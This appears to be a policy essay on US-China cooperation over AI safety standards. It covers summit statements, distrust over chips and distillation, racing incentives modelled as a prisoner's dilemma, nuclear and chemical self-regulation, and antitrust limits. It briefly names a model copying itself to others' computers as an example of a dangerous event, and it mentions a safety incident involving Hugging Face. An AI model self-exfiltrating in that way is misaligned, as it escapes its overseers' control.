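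On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would be the most useful step for a shared standard. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work.

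The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The report doesn't include a reply from Trump on AI, and it doesn't mention military decisions or test methods.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing from both? |
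|---|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Yes |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Yes |
| Exchange of test methods | Bessent expected it in November | Not in Xinhua's report on Shenzhen | No |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in November, according to Bessent | Xi spoke only of human control of AI in general | No |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Agreed in November, according to press reports | Xi called for coordination on safety risks | No |

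*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) does not list the guardrails. So far, the US and Chinese governments have committed in writing to talk and to warn each other, and neither commitment requires companies to do anything.

Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A voluntary company standard would avoid this objection unless someone proposed making it compulsory.

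### Why do the two sides distrust each other?

**Export controls** are China's main complaint. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and Beijing regards this as an attempt to hold China back. Washington tightened the limits again just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips among the disputes left open. The controls directly affect verification, because if an agreement required China to declare its AI chips, Washington would also learn how well the controls were working and perhaps where the smuggled chips had gone.

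Complaints about copying come mainly from the United States. In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's answers, which can be much cheaper than discovering the same methods from scratch. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission, and in September the US government issued a security warning about the practice. Distillation gives American developers an incentive to publish less about how their models reason, even when that information would help a safety reviewer.

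Americans disagree about **open-weight models**. Anthropic stresses that anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. But American technology companies use Chinese models and resisted restrictions on them, and the government exempted these models from its voluntary pre-release reviews. As a result, according to the Center for American Progress, Chinese models face fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones do. Xi has made openness central to China's AI diplomacy. A standard that required models to pass a test before release would affect Chinese companies most, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

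Anthropic and Singer draw different conclusions from **state influence** over Chinese AI companies. Anthropic describes Chinese developers as under the Communist Party's control and notes that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Singer sees the companies' closeness to government as a reason to take their commitments seriously, since industry promises in China usually follow official priorities. Both can be right, because a ministry that can make 17 companies keep a promise can also order them to stop keeping it.

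American companies also have to follow government orders. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Because the company could not easily separate its users by nationality, it switched the models off for everyone, and they stayed unavailable for weeks. Any government whose hospitals or ministries had begun to rely on the models would have learned that Washington could suddenly cut off access.

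The last obstacle is the fear that openness helps the other side. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he ruled out a pause, saying that China would not pause. The Center for American Progress wanted five results from the September talks, including a joint declaration that research on how to align and control AI should be public. The Center would not extend this openness to other AI research. It argues that the United States might gain even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their open-weight models safer. This argument is persuasive for methods that only make a model more controllable, but some methods also make it more useful to customers, and companies will be slower to share those.

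### How do Chinese analysts see the American proposals?

Chinese officials and state media generally welcome cooperation on AI but reject rules that treat China as the problem. In May the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States and warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" (Tian, 2026, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

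The state broadcaster CCTV was more specific in a post published as G20 ministers met in North Carolina, shortly before the New York session. Many observers read the post as China's conditions for the talks. The two sides would have to distinguish between genuine security threats and technological competition, and the United States would have to show that any rules bind its own companies. CCTV also attacked Anthropic by name and asked why Washington did not first investigate its own developers and have third parties audit them.

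The first condition is reasonable but hard to apply, because the same ability can be both dangerous and commercially valuable. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers break into a hospital's systems, but also helps security companies earn money. Negotiators might do better with a short list of events, such as a model copying itself to somebody else's computers, than with a general definition.

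The Center for American Progress believes the United States has mostly met the second condition. State attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models. This assessment seems generous, because the Illinois audits do not begin until January 2028. The White House also still keeps its rules for reviewing models secret, so Chinese officials cannot confirm that those rules bind anyone.

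Two analysts at Fudan, Yao Xu and Guo Borui, make a fuller case against Anthropic in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They examine an essay from June in which Dario Amodei proposed compulsory testing of the largest models by qualified third parties. Their argument has three main parts:

- **Cost.** Anthropic already pays for extensive testing, so a universal requirement would cost it little. Start-ups, universities and open-source developers would have to find the money and computing power, and Anthropic would face less competition.
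- **Scope.** Amodei wants to ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic use. Yao and Guo reply that a policy meant to protect humanity would not stop at the American border.
- **Ideology.** Amodei would have a coalition of democracies coordinate the rules while also tightening chip controls. In the analysts' view this ties technical standards to political values, and serves Washington's strategy as well as Anthropic's business.

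The objection about cost is the weakest. Amodei's rule would apply only above a threshold of computing power, and few universities or start-ups train models with anywhere near 10^26 operations. A company can also profit from a rule that is good for everyone else. The objection about ideology is much harder to answer. If the same coalition writes the safety rules and decides who may buy chips, a government outside it has good reason to suspect that the safety rules are there to support the chip restrictions.

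### Can Anthropic want both a lead and an agreement?

In its May paper, Anthropic argues that the United States should tighten chip controls and stop distillation to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, roughly four to eight times the gap Raschka measured in December. Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and thinks they will go best if America is well ahead. It argues that in a close race, companies release models sooner and test them less, and governments hesitate to regulate.

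The size of the lead is plausible on Anthropic's assumptions. It cites an estimate that, with stricter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and both countries have equally good ones, China would need

log 11 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years

of progress to match an American model with an eleventh of the computing power. The second assumption is doubtful. The paper says that most gains in ability have historically come from using more computing power, but in December Anthropic's own chief science officer attributed most recent progress to algorithms. A Chinese laboratory with better algorithms could close the gap faster, though it would still need chips to discover them.

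A lead over China would also not change the race among American companies. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, citing competitors in general. OpenAI and Google would still be competitors even if every Chinese developer were two years behind.

Anthropic writes that a lead is needed to obtain "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. That is an ordinary negotiating aim, but the larger difficulty is that China has little reason to help a rival gain that lead. China might accept an incident-reporting form or a common test from Anthropic even while the company campaigns for tighter chip controls, but it is very unlikely to accept a limit on development that would preserve an American lead.

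The Center for American Progress thinks self-interest could be enough, even without trust. It supposes that the Chinese government feels in control of its own developers and worries more that an American company will rush out a model nobody can control. If so, Chinese officials would want to know exactly what American safety standards require, whoever wrote them.

### Could a wider group of countries set the standard?

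In the newest proposal, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Companies have begun to build standards on two of those four subjects. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and the EU, so states that had no part in the White House Accord would have a say. But it works by consensus, and during its own presidency this year the United States promoted "Carolina Principles" that would reserve new regulation for new problems. Loss of control might qualify as a new problem, which would give British negotiators a starting point.

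China has set up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. At its launch this year, Xi called for openness, which most headlines covered, but also for AI to stay secure and always under human control. The Center for American Progress describes the organization as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. If each government promotes standards through a group that the other has not joined, companies that sell in both markets may have to complete two sets of paperwork.

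The national AI institutes have done the most practical work. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched an international network in November 2024. Their joint tests, such as the one on Llama 3.1, address the kind of problem a shared standard has to solve. China was not a member, but in February 2025 it created a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the network could invite to a joint test.

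The United Nations has nearly universal membership but limited technical capacity. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI, which China co-sponsored, and then a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use AI, which the United States co-sponsored. Both were broad and nonbinding. In 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. The United States objected when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in 2026. The panel could still serve a modest purpose, such as judging whether two countries' test methods measure the same thing.

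### Would states accept rules they did not write?

Governments sometimes accept the same standards. In 1988 central bankers from a small group of rich countries agreed in Basel on how much capital a bank should hold against losses. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the rules, though most had no part in writing them. China did not join the Basel committee until 2009. Adopting the rules helped a country's banks do business abroad, and each government wrote them into its own law and supervised its own banks.

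The comparison is only partly encouraging, because public officials wrote the Basel rules, while a standard from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would come from three companies with products to sell. Governments could address this by putting the text through a body in which they all have a vote. China adopted the international standard for managing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42001, as a national standard in 2024, and Chinese experts take part in the committee responsible for it. The drawback is that such standards can take four or five years to develop.

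Singer explains that foundational ideas in Chinese policy need distinctively Chinese roots to seem legitimate, so Beijing often launches a domestic version before joining an international effort. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before signing the British-led Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. American companies might therefore achieve more, and sooner, by publishing a standard that others may copy freely than by collecting Chinese signatures. The Chinese standards committee TC260 could issue its own version, and specialists from both countries could compare the two line by line.

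Shared standards would work best for forms and measurements. A Chinese incident report form is just as useful as any other if it collects the same facts, whoever wrote the questions first. Governments will want to decide for themselves how much risk to accept and who may inspect their companies. The many countries with no frontier developer to regulate also have an interest in hearing promptly when a foreign model has entered their systems or is about to be switched off. A standard that provided for this notice would be useful to them.

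## What would make companies keep a shared standard?

AI developers have three main reasons to break a shared standard or stay out of it. A developer that ignores the standard can overtake those that follow it. Outsiders would miss many breaches, because most of the relevant work happens inside the company. And a newcomer that never agreed to the standard can win customers from the companies that did.

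A simple game shows how strong the temptation to race can be. Suppose two developers each choose, with every new generation of models, whether to slow down for safety work or race. The table gives the first developer's reward in arbitrary units.

| First developer's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the American developers.

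Companies can escape the dilemma if they expect to face it repeatedly. A developer that races while its rival slows down gains an extra 2 in that round. If the rival then races too, the developer loses 2 in every later round. Let d be the chance, after each round, that another one follows. The developer can expect d/(1 − d) later rounds, so it does better to keep slowing down if

2 × d/(1 − d) > 2,

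which means that d must exceed 50%. Newcomers raise this figure. If they take enough customers to cut the reward for mutual restraint from 3 to 2, racing brings an extra 3 at once and costs only 1 in each later round, so d must exceed 75%.

In AI, d may be low. The July employee statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), notes that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A developer that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead has little reason to fear what its rivals do afterwards.

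Companies copy safety practices that attract staff, so concern for reputation works against racing. Amodei encourages this by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that some candidates name a practice only to fit in. Because recruits can respond only to practices they can see, this pressure does nothing about a breach that a company hides.

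### What did Anthropic's delay cost?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, welcomed the waiting period but estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) gives this estimate and adds that the true figure is probably slightly higher.

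*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of waiting periods.

| Limit | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before each use in research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
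| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Both sets of estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so they do not confirm each other. The estimates for waiting periods also assume that the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. But the small effects make sense, because during a wait researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one, and Anthropic's other research continues during its pretraining delay.

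Investors did not seem to find the limits costly. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though the announcement also included proposals for new laws.

The delay is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if restraint required a large sacrifice. Amodei hopes pacing could provide an extra year or two, and Lifland thinks many years are necessary. A developer that can give up three days while its rivals keep going is much less likely to give up a year, and the rivals would gain far more by breaking an agreement that lasted that long.

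### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In October, Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), dismissed the White House Accord and called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Self-regulation has worked better in other industries, at least when they were under pressure.

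In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within a year, American nuclear operators had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to write safety criteria and inspect its members' plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees drew on more than 100 interviews and found that safety practices were appalling before the accident and that the industry's effort to improve them was surprisingly successful.

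The operators had financial reasons to care about one another's plants. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all of them may have to contribute if an accident at one plant causes enough damage. Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, argues that Three Mile Island made them realize they were insuring each other. He adds that a plant outside INPO would be almost impossible to insure. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, an article from INPO's first year, already describes a plan to make eligibility for insurance depend on following the institute's recommendations.

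INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the power to close a plant. It twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. And INPO embarrassed managers by showing the heads of all the companies how each plant had scored. After the commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 because operators had slept on duty, INPO criticized the plant's owner so harshly that the company's top two executives left.

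Rees's study has no comparison group, and the commission tightened its own rules in the same years, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the idea spread across the Cold War divide. Operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow in May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall fell. Its members send engineers to review one another's plants, and they began without a treaty. American and Chinese AI developers could likewise compare failures before their governments agreed on anything. But the association keeps its reviews confidential, so governments cannot use them to check an agreement. Membership doesn't guarantee safety either. The owner of Japan's Fukushima plant had been a member for more than 20 years when the 2011 disaster happened.

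### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

Chemical companies also acted after a disaster. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favorable opinion of the industry. The industry's main American trade association launched a program called Responsible Care in October 1989. Every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress.

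King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other companies did. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that plants must report to the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's releases with the estimated normal amount for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry, so a company could not look better just by being small or making cleaner products.

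They found no evidence that Responsible Care had made its members improve faster, and some of their tests suggested that members improved more slowly than other companies. They also found that companies with worse records than others in their branch were more likely to belong. Membership may have shielded careless companies, because outsiders could no longer easily tell them from careful ones. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the codes.

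The study measures only toxic releases, not accidents. It could also miss benefits that spread to the whole industry, for example if members trained their suppliers. But it is stronger evidence than Rees's on whether a program changes behavior, because it compares members with non-members.

The association later changed the program. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes its reply that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security program with outside verification. King believes that his work with Lenox helped bring about improvements, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

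### Why did one work better than the other?

King argues in the Tuck article that effective programs rely on outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, and usually have a third party check compliance. They also give members a place to negotiate new rules. INPO had all three. Responsible Care held many meetings but lacked independent checks in its early years.

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | AI developers in late 2026 |
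|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | INPO's inspectors | Each company | Under the Accord, an auditor that each company hires |
| Who pays for one member's accident | Potentially every operator | Mostly that company | Mostly that company |
| What backs the rules | Insurers, and a regulator that can close plants | Expulsion, which the association never used | State and European fines, and lawsuits |
| Do members compete? | Hardly, since most served separate regions | Yes | Yes, intensely |
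| Newcomers | Very few | Many companies outside the program | Several, including Chinese developers |

On most of these points, AI developers are more like the chemical companies than the nuclear operators. The most important difference may be that nuclear operators didn't compete with each other. A utility in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia how to run a reactor, whereas a safety method that Anthropic gives to OpenAI may also make OpenAI's products more attractive.

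Companies that never join are another problem. Nash points out that companies can enjoy many of the collective benefits of trade association codes without joining. If a shared standard reassures the public, a developer that ignores it also benefits.

### What can punish an AI company?

**Fines** vary enormously. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows developers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission gained the power to impose these fines in August 2026. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about ten minutes' revenue, while 3% is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. Only the European fine is large enough to affect whether a developer launches a model early.

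**The FTC** can act against companies that deceive their customers. A developer that advertises a standard and secretly ignores it could be breaking the law, even if the standard is voluntary. The commission usually has to obtain an order before it can impose a large penalty. Facebook, for example, accepted an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI this year over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Because a company can't be punished for breaking a promise it never made, this pressure could also discourage developers from joining a standard or lead them to keep their promises vague.

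**Lawsuits** can also affect companies that never joined the standard. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Courts often consider an industry's usual practice when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. If most developers followed a shared standard, a newcomer that ignored it would have a weaker defense after an accident. Amodei argues, and Mowshowitz agrees, that complying with AI regulation should not protect a company from such suits, and that liability alone would not ensure safety. Liability is not enough partly because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

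**Insurance** worked for nuclear power partly because a law made operators help pay for one another's accidents. Insurers have few past AI losses to base prices on, and in late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from business policies. A compulsory pool, which Congress would probably have to create, would make every frontier developer share the cost of the others' accidents. OpenAI would then have a reason to care how carefully xAI tests its models.

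**Public purchasing** would let governments reward compliance without creating a new regulator, by buying only from developers that follow the standard. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A contract of that size is a small share of a large developer's revenue, but losing a government's approval might worry other customers. A government can also use its buying power against safety limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to cut off Anthropic because it refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

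**Federal law** could do more than any of these to make companies keep a shared standard. Three proposals were before Congress in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Main weakness as a way to enforce a standard |
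|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A federal regulator with power to block models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model is released | A developer might still gain from using an unreleased model itself |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on the pace of progress | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

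A developer that expects to earn $5 billion from an early launch may accept a $1.5 billion fine, but it earns nothing from a launch that the government blocks. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed letting the government block the deployment of models. In November he extended the proposal to training and internal use, which would cover the gap in the MONITOR Act.

### When does cooperation become a cartel?

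American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, and weigh the benefits and harms of others under the "rule of reason". Most cooperation on safety is probably legal, but an agreement to slow AI development might not be.

| What developers share or agree | Antitrust risk | Main concern |
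|---|---|---|
| Software flaws, failed safeguards and incidents | Low | The details might also reveal business plans |
| A common test or report form | Low if any developer can use it | Large companies might design it to shut out small ones |
| Prices, launch dates or plans for unreleased models | High | Rivals could stop competing without a formal agreement |
| A limit on training or releases | Very high without government approval | It restricts competition directly |

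In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. To limit antitrust risk, a common report form should ask AI developers to publish facts about finished training runs. Developers could send their future plans to a regulator or reviewer, but not to one another.

A joint limit can be illegal even when the motives behind it are good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A closer parallel is the Justice Department's 1969 case against the big American carmakers, which it accused of using an agreement to share pollution-control technology as a way of delaying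 it. The carmakers settled and agreed to stop. An agreement among AI companies to slow down would have a different aim, but a judge would see it as the same kind of agreement.

AI users in Florida and California have filed an antitrust suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing in public to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The suit alleges possible harm to paying subscribers, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports. The users will have to prove an actual agreement, since companies may make similar public statements independently. Asking Washington to support pacing is also generally lawful, because competitors may lobby the government together. But even a weak suit can lead lawyers to tell their companies to stop talking to each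 other.

The developers want more protection from antitrust law, and they asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told an audience in September that, in his personal opinion, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an exemption at once (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Some senators were friendlier, and had tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

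Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable. Rules that are expensive to follow can keep out newcomers, and an exemption could let the remaining companies divide the market. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a survey in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Another objected that officials should not weigh safety against competition, and cited the engineers' case.

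Such a letter would suit a shared incident form or test. It would do less for a joint limit, because it does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. Congress could pass an exemption that blocks such suits. A narrow version has a precedent from 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to approve an agreement among medical suppliers. The approval gave them a defense against antitrust suits while officials supervised their work. It would be simplest for the government to set the limit itself, since companies that obey a law do not need an agreement with one another. But American approval would not bind competition authorities in Europe or China, so an international limit would need similar protection there.

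### Who punishes a government?

An agreement between states depends on each government enforcing it against its own companies. If a Chinese developer broke a shared limit and the Chinese government fined it, the US government could treat the breach as the company's alone. If the Chinese government did nothing, the US government would have reason to suspect that Chinese officials had approved the breach.

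But governments can stop enforcing their own laws. In 1997 the United States and other rich countries signed a convention that required each to prosecute its own companies for bribing foreign officials. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the American law, arguing that it put American companies at a disadvantage, and prosecutors resumed under narrower guidelines that June. A government that feared losing the AI race could make the same argument. National enforcement is even less useful when the government itself breaks the standard, for instance through a secret military project.

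No international court can compel a major power to obey its rulings. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a UN resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 a tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China refused to accept the ruling. The United States and China would therefore have to enforce an AI agreement on each other.

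If one company broke the standard, the others could **withdraw**. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but did not leave the treaty until August 2019, after giving six months' notice. A five-year delay would be far too long for AI, and even six months might be too long. Withdrawal also ends the limit for everyone, so it may be better as a threat than as a response to a small breach.

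**Reciprocity** allows smaller steps. If one country used more computing power than the agreement allowed, the other could use the same extra amount. This would remove the advantage of cheating but add to the development that both wanted to limit. Governments could avoid that by responding in another area, such as by suspending an exchange of test methods or a trade concession.

**Trade measures** have worked in some agreements. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that had not joined, and every country eventually did. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends learning from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and can blacklist countries that ignore them. The task force blacklisted Russia in 2000 and removed it two years later, after Russia passed a law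 against money laundering. In 2023, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the task force suspended Russia's membership but did not blacklist it again, although Ukraine had asked for this. Sanctioning a large country requires other countries to agree, and some may prefer to keep trading with it.

The United States and China can hurt each other economically. In October 2025 China announced broad export controls on rare earths, which many industries need, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Both sides backed down within weeks. Such threats are useful for deterring a large breach but out of proportion to a small one, such as a late incident report. Washington has also used up part of its leverage, because it already restricts sales of AI chips to China. It could relax those restrictions in stages while China complied, and restore them after a breach. More chips would help Chinese developers, so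 Washington would probably do this only if inspectors could see where the chips went.
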